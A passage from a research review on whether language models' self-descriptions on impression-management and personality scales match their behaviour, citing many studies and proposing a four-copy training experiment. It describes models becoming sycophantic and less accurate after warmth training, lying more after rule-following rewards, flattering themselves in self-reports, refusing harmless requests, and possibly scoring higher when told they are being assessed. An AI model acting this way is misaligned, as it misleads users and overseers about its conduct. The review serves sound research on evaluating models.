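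A short description in the system prompt can have a similar effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested post-trained models for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The models had seen different text about AI earlier in training, but post-training removed most of the resulting differences in these traits. Telling the models in the system prompt that they were helpful, honest and harmless lowered all three scores. Because a prompt does not retrain a model, scores like these can improve without any lasting change in the model.

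### Training a habit and asking about it

To test whether a model's self-reports change with its behaviour, researchers can train a habit into it without ever describing the habit, as Betley and colleagues did in 2025. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran that study's three settings in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. In one, the model learned to prefer a gamble to a smaller guaranteed sum; in another, to write code with security holes; and in the third, to get the other person in a conversation to say a particular word without realising that this was the aim.

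The researchers then asked the models about themselves. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model from the original study described its attitude to lotteries as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives "The code I write is insecure" as an example of how a model trained on bad code can describe itself. In Bozoukov and colleagues' version, the answers matched the trained habit in all cases for risk, more than 80 per cent for code, and between 56 and 72 per cent for the word game.

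Writing insecure code reflects badly on a model, so one that had only learned to speak well of itself would presumably have kept calling its code secure. In this case, the model's description of itself seems to have changed to match its behavior.

Some of these answers may not reflect self-knowledge. One of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and a model that has learned to take gambles can answer it by making nearly the same choice again. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that a single fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity reproduced nearly the whole effect, so the training may simply have made the idea of risk more prominent. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, also described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, is harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using randomly generated weights for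 the features of each option. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

This ability seems narrow. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the risk-taking adjustment to the questions about code, only about a fifth of the answers fitted the habit of writing insecure code. In the opposite direction, the share was about a tenth. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this kind of self-awareness unreliable without training. An impression management scale covers many habits, and a model might describe one correctly and another incorrectly.

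In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model toxic in general, and then trained it to behave well again. The model rated itself as significantly more harmful after the first round of training than before it or after the second.

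This is further evidence that a model's self-report can follow its conduct, and that training can change its whole character. If training on wrong trivia answers changed only the habit in the examples, the model would get worse at trivia, but we wouldn't expect it to start calling itself harmful, since a wrong answer about the capital of Australia isn't cruel. The new self-description is easier to explain if the wrong answers pushed the model towards the kind of character who would give them.

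Ordinary habits may differ from habits that researchers have just installed. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the predictions with what the models did. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their behavior (r = .04). Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" worked somewhat better (r = .16). The models also judged themselves too favorably, estimating that they would do something harmful about 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general.

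The models seem to have a general idea of how assistants behave and add some self-flattery when the question is about "you", which is roughly what trained self-description predicts. But Blandfort and Pawar tested finished assistants, so their results don't show that post-training caused the flattery. Base models learn from text written by people, who also tend to describe themselves more kindly than they describe others.

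Models trained on records of their own behaviour got better at predicting the behaviour in those records. But the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

### Training a character on purpose

AI companies now train the assistant's character deliberately, but they keep many of the details private. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a full method and tested it on three small models with 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. They first wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model followed these statements in its replies, and the small model was trained to prefer those replies to its own, so at this stage it learned mainly from examples of behavior.

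In the next stage, Maiya and colleagues trained the small model to describe itself. They had it write 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia entry on its character and values, and 2,000 conversations with itself, then trained it on this material.

The test of how well the persona lasted began with a reply from the original model, written in its usual helpful manner. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. Another program tried to recognise the persona from the continuation, with its accuracy scored from 0 to 1. The scores were between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained only on the examples, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models also trained on their own self-descriptions.

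So training a model on descriptions of itself can change how it behaves. A trained self-description is therefore harder to tell apart from a trained disposition, because a developer who trains only the self-description may also get some matching behavior. However, most of these personas were ways of talking, and a model can probably live up to a description of itself as sarcastic more easily than to one as honest.

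Maiya and colleagues distrusted self-reports, so they measured character through choices. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a second model judged from the reply which trait it had picked. After training, the models chose the intended traits more often and the opposite traits less often, although the written statements had described only the intended traits. When the three models received the loving persona, the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rose from .44 to .87. Both results would be expected if training shapes a whole character.

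*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) suggests that honesty may be harder to train than a preference. The researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a set of rules that included being honest, preferring six listed cheeses and being pro-American. By the end, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which it had rarely done before. Its rate of lying on the MASK benchmark's factual questions fell during the first two stages of training, but rose almost to its starting level after the last stage, in which another model rewarded answers that followed the rules. When the researchers later rewarded the model for breaking its rules, it learned to break them.

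Measurements of a model's internal activity might eventually show whether training has changed its character, without asking the model about itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for the assistant persona in this activity, building on earlier research that linked particular traits to directions in it. A shift along a direction associated with honesty would still not show how often the model misleads people.

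### Kindness at the expense of accuracy

Honesty and agreeableness can also conflict. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared them with the originals on general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

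| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and an expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The question and the user's own wrong answer | 11 |

The warm models were about 40 per cent more likely than the originals to agree with a user's false belief, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

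Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style mostly left their accuracy unchanged or improved it, so the training process itself probably did not cause the errors. The researchers suggest that models may learn the trade-off from human conversation, where people often soften hard truths, or from raters who reward warmth over correctness.

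A warm model could truthfully rate itself as kind and considerate and still be wrong to say that it never misleads anyone. In people, honesty-humility predicts cheating better than agreeableness does. Evidence that post-training makes models more agreeable therefore doesn't show that they accurately answer the honesty items on an impression management scale.

A model can mislead a user without lying. A warm model that agrees with a sad user's wrong answer may have treated the user's opinion as evidence and changed its answer too easily, which would be a fault in an adviser.

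Making a model warmer doesn't always make it less accurate. In Maiya and colleagues' study, training the loving persona left one model's score on a test of common falsehoods almost unchanged and raised another's slightly, though the third lost about seven points. Their "flourishing" persona, which cares about people's wellbeing and tells them hard truths, suppressed traits such as arrogance, as the loving persona did, but was more focused on ethics and less inclined to flatter. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a simple kind of fine-tuning and don't claim that every way of making a model warm will reduce its accuracy. Companies may use more careful methods.

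They did not ask the models to describe themselves. But warmth training would be a good test of what self-descriptions track, because it can improve some of the conduct that an impression management scale asks about and worsen other conduct. Suppose a model answers six items from such a scale before and after warmth training. The scores in this example are invented and run from 1 to 7, with higher always meaning more virtuous.

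| Items | Before | After, if it reports its conduct accurately | After, if it gives a stock self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing, gossip, speaking ill of a friend, getting even | 5 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| Lying, covering up mistakes | 5 each | 3 each | 6 each |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 36 |

Both models have become kinder and less honest, but the accurate model's total stays the same while the other's rises by 6. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to look at the honesty items separately and compare the answers with what each model tells its users.

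## Whether self-descriptions match behaviour and outside ratings

Checking whether a model's answers about itself are true requires comparing them with what it does. Psychologists have done this for people using friends' ratings and games in which people report die rolls that no one else sees. Researchers have built rough equivalents for language models. Some give a model a questionnaire and then a task in which it can act rashly or give in to pressure. Others show its replies to human readers and ask them to describe the model.

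This work studies personality traits and habits such as caution or long-windedness, and none of it uses an impression management scale. It bears on those scales indirectly, by addressing how far readers can trust models' self-descriptions.

### Questionnaires and behavioural tasks

Han and colleagues found that post-trained models rate themselves as more agreeable than base models do. To test whether such ratings predict behaviour, they gave 12 post-trained models, from very small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same questionnaires and then behavioural tasks.

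| Task | What the model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards bring rewards and bad ones bring penalties | Risk-taking |
| Word pairing | Matches names from two social groups with good and bad words | Stereotyping |
| Factual questions | Answers, says how confident it is, then reviews the answer and rates its confidence again | Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether the two confidence ratings agree |
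| Moral dilemmas | Answers alone, then again after a user takes the opposite view | Sycophancy |

In people, personality predicts some of this behaviour. Agreeable people tend to go along with others' opinions, for example, and people with good self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. Han and colleagues checked whether the models' self-ratings were related to their choices in the same directions. About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the same direction as in people.

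More of the links were significant than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance, so the self-ratings may have been related to behaviour. But the links ran in the same direction as in humans only about half the time, which is what chance would produce. Knowing only that a model rated itself as agreeable therefore wouldn't show whether it was more or less likely to give in to a user.

The largest models came closer to the human pattern. Counting all links, significant or not, small Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Only the last figure was clearly better than chance, and one clear case among 12 is weak evidence that self-ratings become more informative as models grow.

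Han and colleagues then gave the models an agreeable persona in the system prompt and tested whether it affected their answers to the questionnaire and the dilemmas. A set of questionnaire answers one standard deviation higher on agreeableness had about 52 times the odds of coming from a model with the persona (β = 3.95, and e^3.95 ≈ 52). A one-standard-deviation increase in sycophancy in the dilemmas multiplied those odds by only 1.03 (β = 0.03). The sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across three wordings of the persona, and the highest value was statistically significant, so the persona may have had a small effect. A persona with strong self-regulation also changed the questionnaire answers but did not reliably change behaviour in the card game.

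The prompt changed what the models reported about themselves but barely changed their choices, which looks like a small-scale version of trained self-description. However, the dilemmas have no correct answer, and an agreeable person can disagree kindly about a moral question, so sticking to an opinion there is weak evidence of being disagreeable.

A persona can change how outsiders rate a chatbot. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people read a chat with one of two chatbots and filled in a short personality questionnaire about the chatbot. The agreeable chatbot averaged 5.00 for agreeableness and the other 2.38. People also rated the agreeable chatbot as more conscientious, more emotionally stable and more intelligent. Some of these other differences may be due to a halo effect, as in people's ratings of their friends.

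### What human readers see

A mismatch between Big Five scores and behaviour might only mean that a questionnaire written for people describes chatbots badly. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers nobody asked for and agreeing too readily. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Contreras then found five groups of items whose answers rose and fell together.

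To see how the models behave, Contreras sent each one 20 everyday requests five times, which produced 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five traits. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated all the replies, except that each skipped those from its own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | What high scorers do | Self-rating and human readers | Self-rating and model judges | Human readers and model judges |
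|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user, structure their answers | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Keep to the request, withhold judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Give original, confident opinions | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers of help | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

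Ratings by human readers and model judges are the nearest thing to friends' ratings that exists for models. The two groups agreed fairly well about which models were guarded or bold, so there were real differences for the self-ratings to predict. The self-ratings hardly predicted them, and their average correlation with the human ratings was .09 (95 per cent interval −.07 to .18).

Guardedness is the most informative trait to compare because the human readers' ratings were most reliable for it. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model (0.32 standard deviations below), but readers rated it much more guarded than average (1.92 above). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average (1.98 below), but readers rated it slightly more guarded than average.

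Contreras suggests that training may lead models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how cautious they are. These two examples better fit the opposite pattern, in which models learn that refusing harmless requests is a fault and deny doing it. Two models are too few to tell which explanation is right, and on a relative scale some models have to fall below the average.

Careless or inconsistent readers would also lower the correlations. Researchers can estimate how consistent the readers were by splitting each model's ratings into random halves and comparing them, which gives a reliability between 0 and 1. The standard correction is

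corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of human ratings)

For guardedness, correcting for unreliability gives −.14 / √(.94 × .62) ≈ −.18, so unreliable ratings don't explain the lack of a positive link. For verbosity, the correction raises the correlation from .40 to .71, making it the one trait on which models' self-descriptions may be fairly accurate. But self-rated verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12), though it was somewhat better at predicting how often the model offered further help (r = .35).

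The model judges agreed with the self-ratings on responsiveness (.53) much more than the human readers did (.18), although the humans and the judges ranked the models in much the same order. The difference was only just significant (p = .04), in a single test that Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons. Still, it suggests a risk in using one language model to check another's self-ratings. The judges have been through similar post-training and may have learned the same idea of a good assistant as the models they rated. The length and formatting of the replies did not explain the agreement.

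The correlations with human ratings may also be weak because a questionnaire brings out a way of answering that has little to do with how the model replies to ordinary requests. Contreras also wrote some items as short scenarios with four options. The scenarios and the direct statements were meant to measure the same tendencies, but they ranked the models in unrelated orders (the average correlation was −.07). Given this disagreement between formats, it is not surprising that self-reports also disagree with human ratings.

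In *Can LLM “Self-report”?* (2024), Zou, Wang and colleagues had people interact with the chatbots they judged, whereas Contreras's readers only read replies. They created 500 chatbots with different personalities and compared the chatbots' questionnaire scores with the users' impressions. As in Contreras's study, the correlations were weak. The questionnaire scores were also only weakly related to the quality of the conversations.

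### Common cause or priming by context

People's broad traits also predict their specific behaviour poorly. According to Kocielnik and colleagues, the correlation rarely exceeds .20, whereas a person's stated intention to do a specific thing correlates about .47 with doing it. Perhaps models' self-descriptions failed to match their behaviour only because researchers asked such general questions.

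To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models four tasks similar to those in the group's earlier study. They asked each model about its Big Five traits and about the task itself, for example whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. Each model answered under about 54 combinations of settings, which differed in randomness, system prompt and the policy that the questions described, such as playing cautiously or going for gains. The correlations below compare each model with itself across these settings and are averaged over the models.

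In one version, the model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. In the other, it did the task in a new conversation with no record of its answers. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour matched between the two versions under the same settings.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two versions |
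|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence ratings) | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias (word pairing) | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of .40 excluding the bias task. Under the same conditions, the Big Five traits predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most .07 on the other three tasks.

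This kind of correlation can arise in two ways. Training may have left something in the model that shapes both its answers and its actions, which Kocielnik and colleagues call a common cause. Or the answers may influence the actions because they are still in the conversation, which is priming by context. A model continues the text it is given, so if that text includes a promise to resist pressure, resisting is a likely continuation. Only a common cause would still have an effect in a new conversation.

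The results for sycophancy were consistent with priming. The models' answers about it were fairly similar in the two versions (r = .59), but how sycophantic a model was after the questions did not predict how sycophantic it was under the same settings without them. In a few models the relationship was almost perfectly reversed. A researcher who gave a model the questionnaire and the dilemmas in one chat would have concluded that the model could describe itself accurately.

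People's self-ratings predicted their behaviour in a version of the test that the models failed on sycophancy. In Heck and colleagues' data, self-rated honesty-humility predicted cheating just as well when people completed the questionnaire weeks before the task.

The honesty link fell only from .67 to .53, as one would expect from a common cause. But this task measures calibration, or how well a model's stated certainty matches its accuracy, and whether the model stays consistent on review. Someone who says she is 80 per cent sure of each of ten answers and gets eight right is well calibrated, but she could still lie about breaking a mug. The result therefore gives little support to a claim such as "I never cover up my mistakes".

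Kocielnik and colleagues treat the honesty result as provisional because their design made one of their checks impossible. The result also depends heavily on a few models. When they pooled the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link across separate conversations. The large Qwen model, the only clear success in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14.

In the bias task, models that stated a stronger intention to pair the words without bias gave more stereotyped pairings, even when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. Something lasting in the models apparently shapes both the statement and the behaviour, but in opposite directions. A self-report can therefore be consistently related to behaviour and still be misleading. Here the old suspicion behind lie scales, that strong claims to virtue are a reason for distrust, would have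 been right.

Giving the models 30 personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of cases, but it did not restore the link between answers and behaviour in any model that had lost it. For honesty, the correlation fell further, from .53 to .38.

### Who is more agreeable, and whether all of them are

All these correlations measure whether differences in self-ratings correspond to differences in behaviour. They don't depend on how high either set of scores is. As an invented example, suppose five assistants rate their own agreeableness from 1 to 7, and people who know them well rate them too. The table gives two possible sets of outside ratings.

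| Assistant | Self-rating | Outside rating, all agreeable | Outside rating, none agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| B | 6.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| C | 6.4 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| D | 6.5 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| E | 6.6 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Average | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Correlation with self-rating | | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who looked only at the correlations would trust the self-ratings when they are badly wrong. If none of the five assistants is agreeable, the correlation is perfect even though each assistant overrates itself by exactly 3 points. If all five are agreeable, every self-rating is within 0.3 points of the truth, but the correlation is zero because the small differences between the assistants are mostly error.

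A simple formula gives the expected size of the effect. Let T be the variance of the real differences between respondents and E the variance of the errors in each rating. If self-ratings and outside ratings have errors of the same size, and the errors are unrelated, then

correlation = T / (T + E)

The correlation of .45 between students and their acquaintances in de Vries and colleagues' study is what we would expect if true differences had a variance of T = .45 and errors a variance of E = .55. If assistants differ from one another only a third as much as students do, but the errors are just as large, T falls to .45 / 9 = .05, because variance depends on the square of the spread. The expected correlation then falls to .05 / .60, or about .08, even if the assistants describe themselves as accurately as students do.

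Assistants may well be this similar in some respects. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked models for advice on everyday dilemmas and had ten people choose between two courses of action for each one. Even where the people were evenly divided, models from ten families agreed with one another at least 83 per cent of the time on average. Similarity is less likely to explain the weak correlations that Zou and colleagues found, because they deliberately made their chatbots differ.

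The caution applies even more to Han and colleagues and to Kocielnik and colleagues, whose analyses mostly compare a model with itself under different settings. A model with a completely steady disposition and perfectly accurate self-reports would show no correlation in these comparisons, because neither its answers nor its behaviour would vary. The near-zero Big Five results are therefore weak evidence against a trained disposition. The persona experiment is stronger evidence, because the self-ratings changed a lot and the behaviour should have changed with them.

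Similarity between models can't fully explain Contreras's results. If the 25 models had hardly differed in guardedness, the human readers and the model judges would have had little to agree about, but they agreed at .63. The models' self-ratings also differed consistently, but those differences didn't match the differences in the outside ratings, so the self-ratings were useless for telling which models were more guarded.

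The self-ratings could still be roughly right about all 25 models. Contreras reports the comparison for each model in standard deviations from the group's average, so it doesn't show how high or low the ratings were overall. If the 25 self-ratings are close together, a model nearly two standard deviations below the average might have given answers only half a point lower than the others on the five-point scale.

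### Comparing how high the scores are

To test whether models in general overrate themselves, researchers have to compare the level of the self-ratings with the level of the behaviour. Taubenfeld and colleagues tried this with 25 models and four traits. They rewrote questionnaire statements as claims about the advice a model gives, such as that it would recommend an angry person try to see the other side, and created 2,262 matching dilemmas. They compared how strongly each model agreed with the statements to the advice it gave, using only dilemmas on which people were fairly divided.

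Every model rated itself below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option in the dilemmas more than half the time. The models' ranking on the questionnaire also often differed from their ranking in the dilemmas.

It is unclear whether the models, as a group, overstate how careful they are, as they seem to, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't translate into any particular share of impulsive choices. The researchers made sure that both options in each dilemma were reasonable, so a careful person might choose the quicker one quite often. Human participants preferred the impulsive option about 42 per cent of the time across the dilemmas about impulsiveness. To interpret the models' figures, we would need to know how impulsive those same people consider themselves.

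*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers traits closer to impression management. It uses 3,200 scenarios to measure 20 tendencies, including sincerity, fairness, modesty and avoidance of greed, which together make up honesty-humility. For nine open models, it compares questionnaire scores with choices in the scenarios on a common percentage scale. The average gap was 22.7 points, and a fifth of the gaps were 40 points or more.

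The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset. The models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices suggested, which is the opposite of self-flattery. A likelier explanation is that such items don't suit language models, since a model may have nothing to report about how it behaves when upset but still has to give a number. An average gap doesn't show whether models are boasting, being too modest or guessing.

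The gaps are also hard to interpret for the honesty items. Liu and colleagues made the two options in each scenario equally sensible so that a model couldn't do well by always choosing the nicer one. This makes the choices more informative about style, but it means a model that rarely picks the "sincere" option isn't necessarily deceitful.

Behaviour also varied with the situation. The scenarios asked the models to make a choice of their own, advise a user about daily life, advise on a task, or carry out the task. When Liu and colleagues split the scenarios of one kind in half, a model's profile over the 20 tendencies was nearly the same in both halves (r = .93). The profiles for a model's own choices and for its handling of tasks correlated at only .63 on average, so a single self-rating of sincerity could be accurate about one kind of situation and wrong about another. Self-ratings by people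 face a similar difficulty, since Uziel's high scorers reported more self-control in company than alone.

Blandfort and Pawar did not have to match scales, because they asked models for predicted frequencies, which are in the same units as observed ones. The self-flattery they found is the clearest sign so far of a favourable bias in the level of self-ratings, although they measured it by comparing models' opinions of themselves with their opinions of other AI agents.

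Scenarios may be a better guide to behaviour than questionnaires. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave models the personas of police officers and asked them to choose among six reasonable responses to difficult situations at work, one for each HEXACO trait. The personas' choices were stable over repeated runs. They were also more strongly related to the models' scores on separate tests of truthfulness and emotional understanding than answers to HEXACO-style questions were. Most of the results come from one small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

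### Beside the human figure

Contreras's average of .09 for models is much lower than the .45 that de Vries and colleagues found between students' and acquaintances' ratings of impression management. Part of this gap seems to arise because models know themselves less well than people do, but several differences between the studies also push the model figure down.

The students' acquaintances had seen them in many situations, while Contreras's readers were strangers who saw a few replies to ordinary requests. Those requests gave a model little opportunity to lie, gossip or get even with anyone, and none of the five traits covers such conduct. A reader who had worked with one of these models for months might agree with its self-description more, or less.

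The samples also differ greatly in size, with 1,106 students and only 25 models, some of them from the same developer and with similar training. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The 95 per cent interval includes .45 for verbosity, responsiveness and boldness, but not for deference (upper limit .23) or guardedness (.16). However, the average over all five traits is clearly lower than .45.

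Among humans, an agreement of .45 means that acquaintances tend to see high scorers as more scrupulous than other people. This is evidence about order rather than level, so it doesn't confirm that Anna never swears. Her flatmate could rate her well above average and still remember several times when she swore. Nearly all assistants, by contrast, might avoid swearing, so that "I never swear" is close to true for each, but their answers wouldn't help identify the one that swears least.

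## A study design that would separate trait, self-description and faking

None of the studies described so far can explain why models score high on impression management scales, because none compared the models' answers on such scales with their conduct. Speed, Bodroža et al., and Malberg et al. gave models the scales but did not check whether they behaved as they claimed. Contreras, Kocielnik et al., and Blandfort and Pawar measured conduct but gave no impression management scale.

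In the design proposed here, researchers would train four copies of one model in different ways, question each copy about its conduct in two situations, and record how it behaves in other conversations. The design combines other researchers' published methods, but nobody appears to have run it as a whole.

### Four copies of one model

One copy of the model learns only from examples of agreeable conduct, and another only from favourable self-descriptions. A third learns from both. A fourth learns from neither, but still needs training on the same number of neutral replies because any fine-tuning can change a model's answers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used neutral replies this way in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* and found that these replies alone made three models choose "worthy" answers about themselves 14 to 24 percentage points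 more often.

The copies should start from a base model that has had some plain practice in answering questions. A finished assistant has already learned to call itself helpful and honest, so none of its copies could count as trained on "neither". Maiya and colleagues, whose method would supply the conduct examples, started from finished assistants instead.

The examples should show replies that are both kind and honest, so that agreeable conduct does not turn into flattery. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that in nine of 13 models, the more agreeable the persona a model was playing, the more it told users what they wanted to hear. If a user is proud of a budget with a wrong total, the reply might praise the layout and then correct the total. The model can admit a mistake ("I gave you the wrong figure earlier") but should not describe itself ("I always admit my mistakes").

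The self-description examples need the opposite filter. They would include a user asking what the assistant does when it gets something wrong, but never a conversation in which it gets something wrong. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) shows that such filtering is practical. Hao and Ho wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five ideas of what a model's "I" refers to, such as its weights or its goal, and had another model check that none stated or implied a preference, intention or action. A filter for this study can't be as strict, since "I admit my mistakes" describes an action.

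Researchers should also leave a few of the scale's behaviours, such as gossiping, out of all the examples. If the copies change on those behaviours too, training has probably shaped a whole character.

Researchers would need to test each copy at several points in training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a model that learned to make decisions according to set preferences. After 1,000 training steps, it scored 0.82 on the decisions but about 0.25 on describing the preferences behind them. After 3,000 steps, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 steps would have concluded that conduct doesn't affect self-description.

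### Two situations and a record of conduct

The scale needs about 20 items on things a model can do, half of them virtues and half faults. Each item would ask for a frequency, such as how many times out of 100 the model points out its own error when the user hasn't noticed it. After the faults are reversed, the average gives a score from 0 to 100, and an answer of 100 is a claim of improbable virtue in the traditional sense. Researchers can then compare the answers directly with counts of what the model does. They could add a few of the BIDR's items about driving and customs but score them separately. There is no reason to expect conduct training to change those answers, so a rise in their scores would suggest a general habit of choosing the answer that sounds good.

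Each item goes into two new conversations, one presented as an assessment and the other as ordinary work. In the assessment, the message says that the developer will use the answers to decide whether to release the model. In the ordinary version, a user checking a spreadsheet with the model asks how often it would report an error, to decide how many totals to recheck by hand. The earlier part of the conversation should be the same in both, so that only the apparent purpose differs. The 104 requests that *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) drew from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column could supply realistic settings.

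The study measures conduct in separate conversations, so that a model can't act out an answer it has just given. Researchers could insert an error into one of the model's earlier replies and count how often it corrects it, or have a user invite it to speak ill of an absent colleague. Half of these conversations should carry the same notice about an assessment, because a model that thinks it is being watched may behave better and describe that behaviour accurately.

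People who don't know which copy wrote a transcript would then rate it on the same behaviours. This takes many ratings. Contreras's readers gave a median of 37 ratings per model, and the reliability of the resulting averages was between .31 and .62. With n times as many ratings, reliability r becomes

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

so four times as many would raise .31 to about .64.

### What each reading predicts

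| Reading of a high score | Score after conduct training alone | Score after self-description training alone | Assessment compared with ordinary work | Score compared with conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition, correctly reported | Rises with conduct | Rises only if conduct improves | Same, unless conduct differs too | Close in every copy |
| Trained self-description | Hardly changes | Rises even if conduct doesn't | Same | Too high after self-description training |
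| Faking | Already high in the assessment, rises in ordinary work | Already high in the assessment, unchanged in ordinary work | Higher in the assessment, with the same conduct | Close in ordinary work, too high in the assessment |
| Items that don't fit | No consistent change | No consistent change | No consistent difference | Unrelated |

Real results would probably mix these patterns, so researchers should estimate the size of each effect. The following example uses invented numbers. Conduct is the percentage of opportunities in which the copy acted virtuously, and it was the same with and without the assessment notice.

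| Copy trained on | Score in the assessment | Score in ordinary work | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62 | 60 | 40 |
| Conduct only | 68 | 66 | 70 |
| Self-description only | 88 | 86 | 44 |
| Both | 92 | 90 | 72 |

The effect of conduct training is the average of two differences, one between the copies without self-description training and one between the copies with it. For the scores in ordinary work and for conduct, this gives

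effect on score = ½ × [(66 − 60) + (90 − 86)] = 5

effect on conduct = ½ × [(70 − 40) + (72 − 44)] = 29

The same calculation for self-description training gives 25 points on the score and 3 on conduct. The situation adds 2 points in every copy.

The high score in this example therefore comes mostly from training on self-description. That training raised the score by 25 points and hardly changed conduct, whereas the score barely rose when conduct improved by 29 points. There is little sign of faking. Faking would be the better explanation if the copy trained on neither self-description nor conduct had scored 85 in the assessment and 42 in ordinary work, with conduct at 40 in both.

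The copy trained on both is most like a commercial assistant. Its score of 90 would have been about the same however it behaved, since the copy trained only on self-description scores nearly as high and behaves far worse. Because the copy trained on both behaves well 72 per cent of the time, testing it alone would give the misleading impression of a decent assistant that exaggerates a little.

With 400 opportunities per copy, the 3-point effect on conduct has a standard error of about 2.5 points from chance alone, so the true effect could easily be zero. Results also differ between training runs, so each kind of copy needs several runs. In the four models that Wu and colleagues trained three times, the main effect varied between 17.8 and 23.3 points.

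### How far published studies have got

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent for the separate kinds of training. The researchers wrote 1,225 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asks for an opinion, a value or a piece of theory, and the other asks for a choice that should follow from it. For instance, one asks whether children should learn to compete or cooperate, and its partner has a camp counsellor choose between a competitive obstacle course and a team challenge. They trained models on either kind of question alone, always against the model's original answer, and this had weak and unpredictable effects on answers to the other kind.

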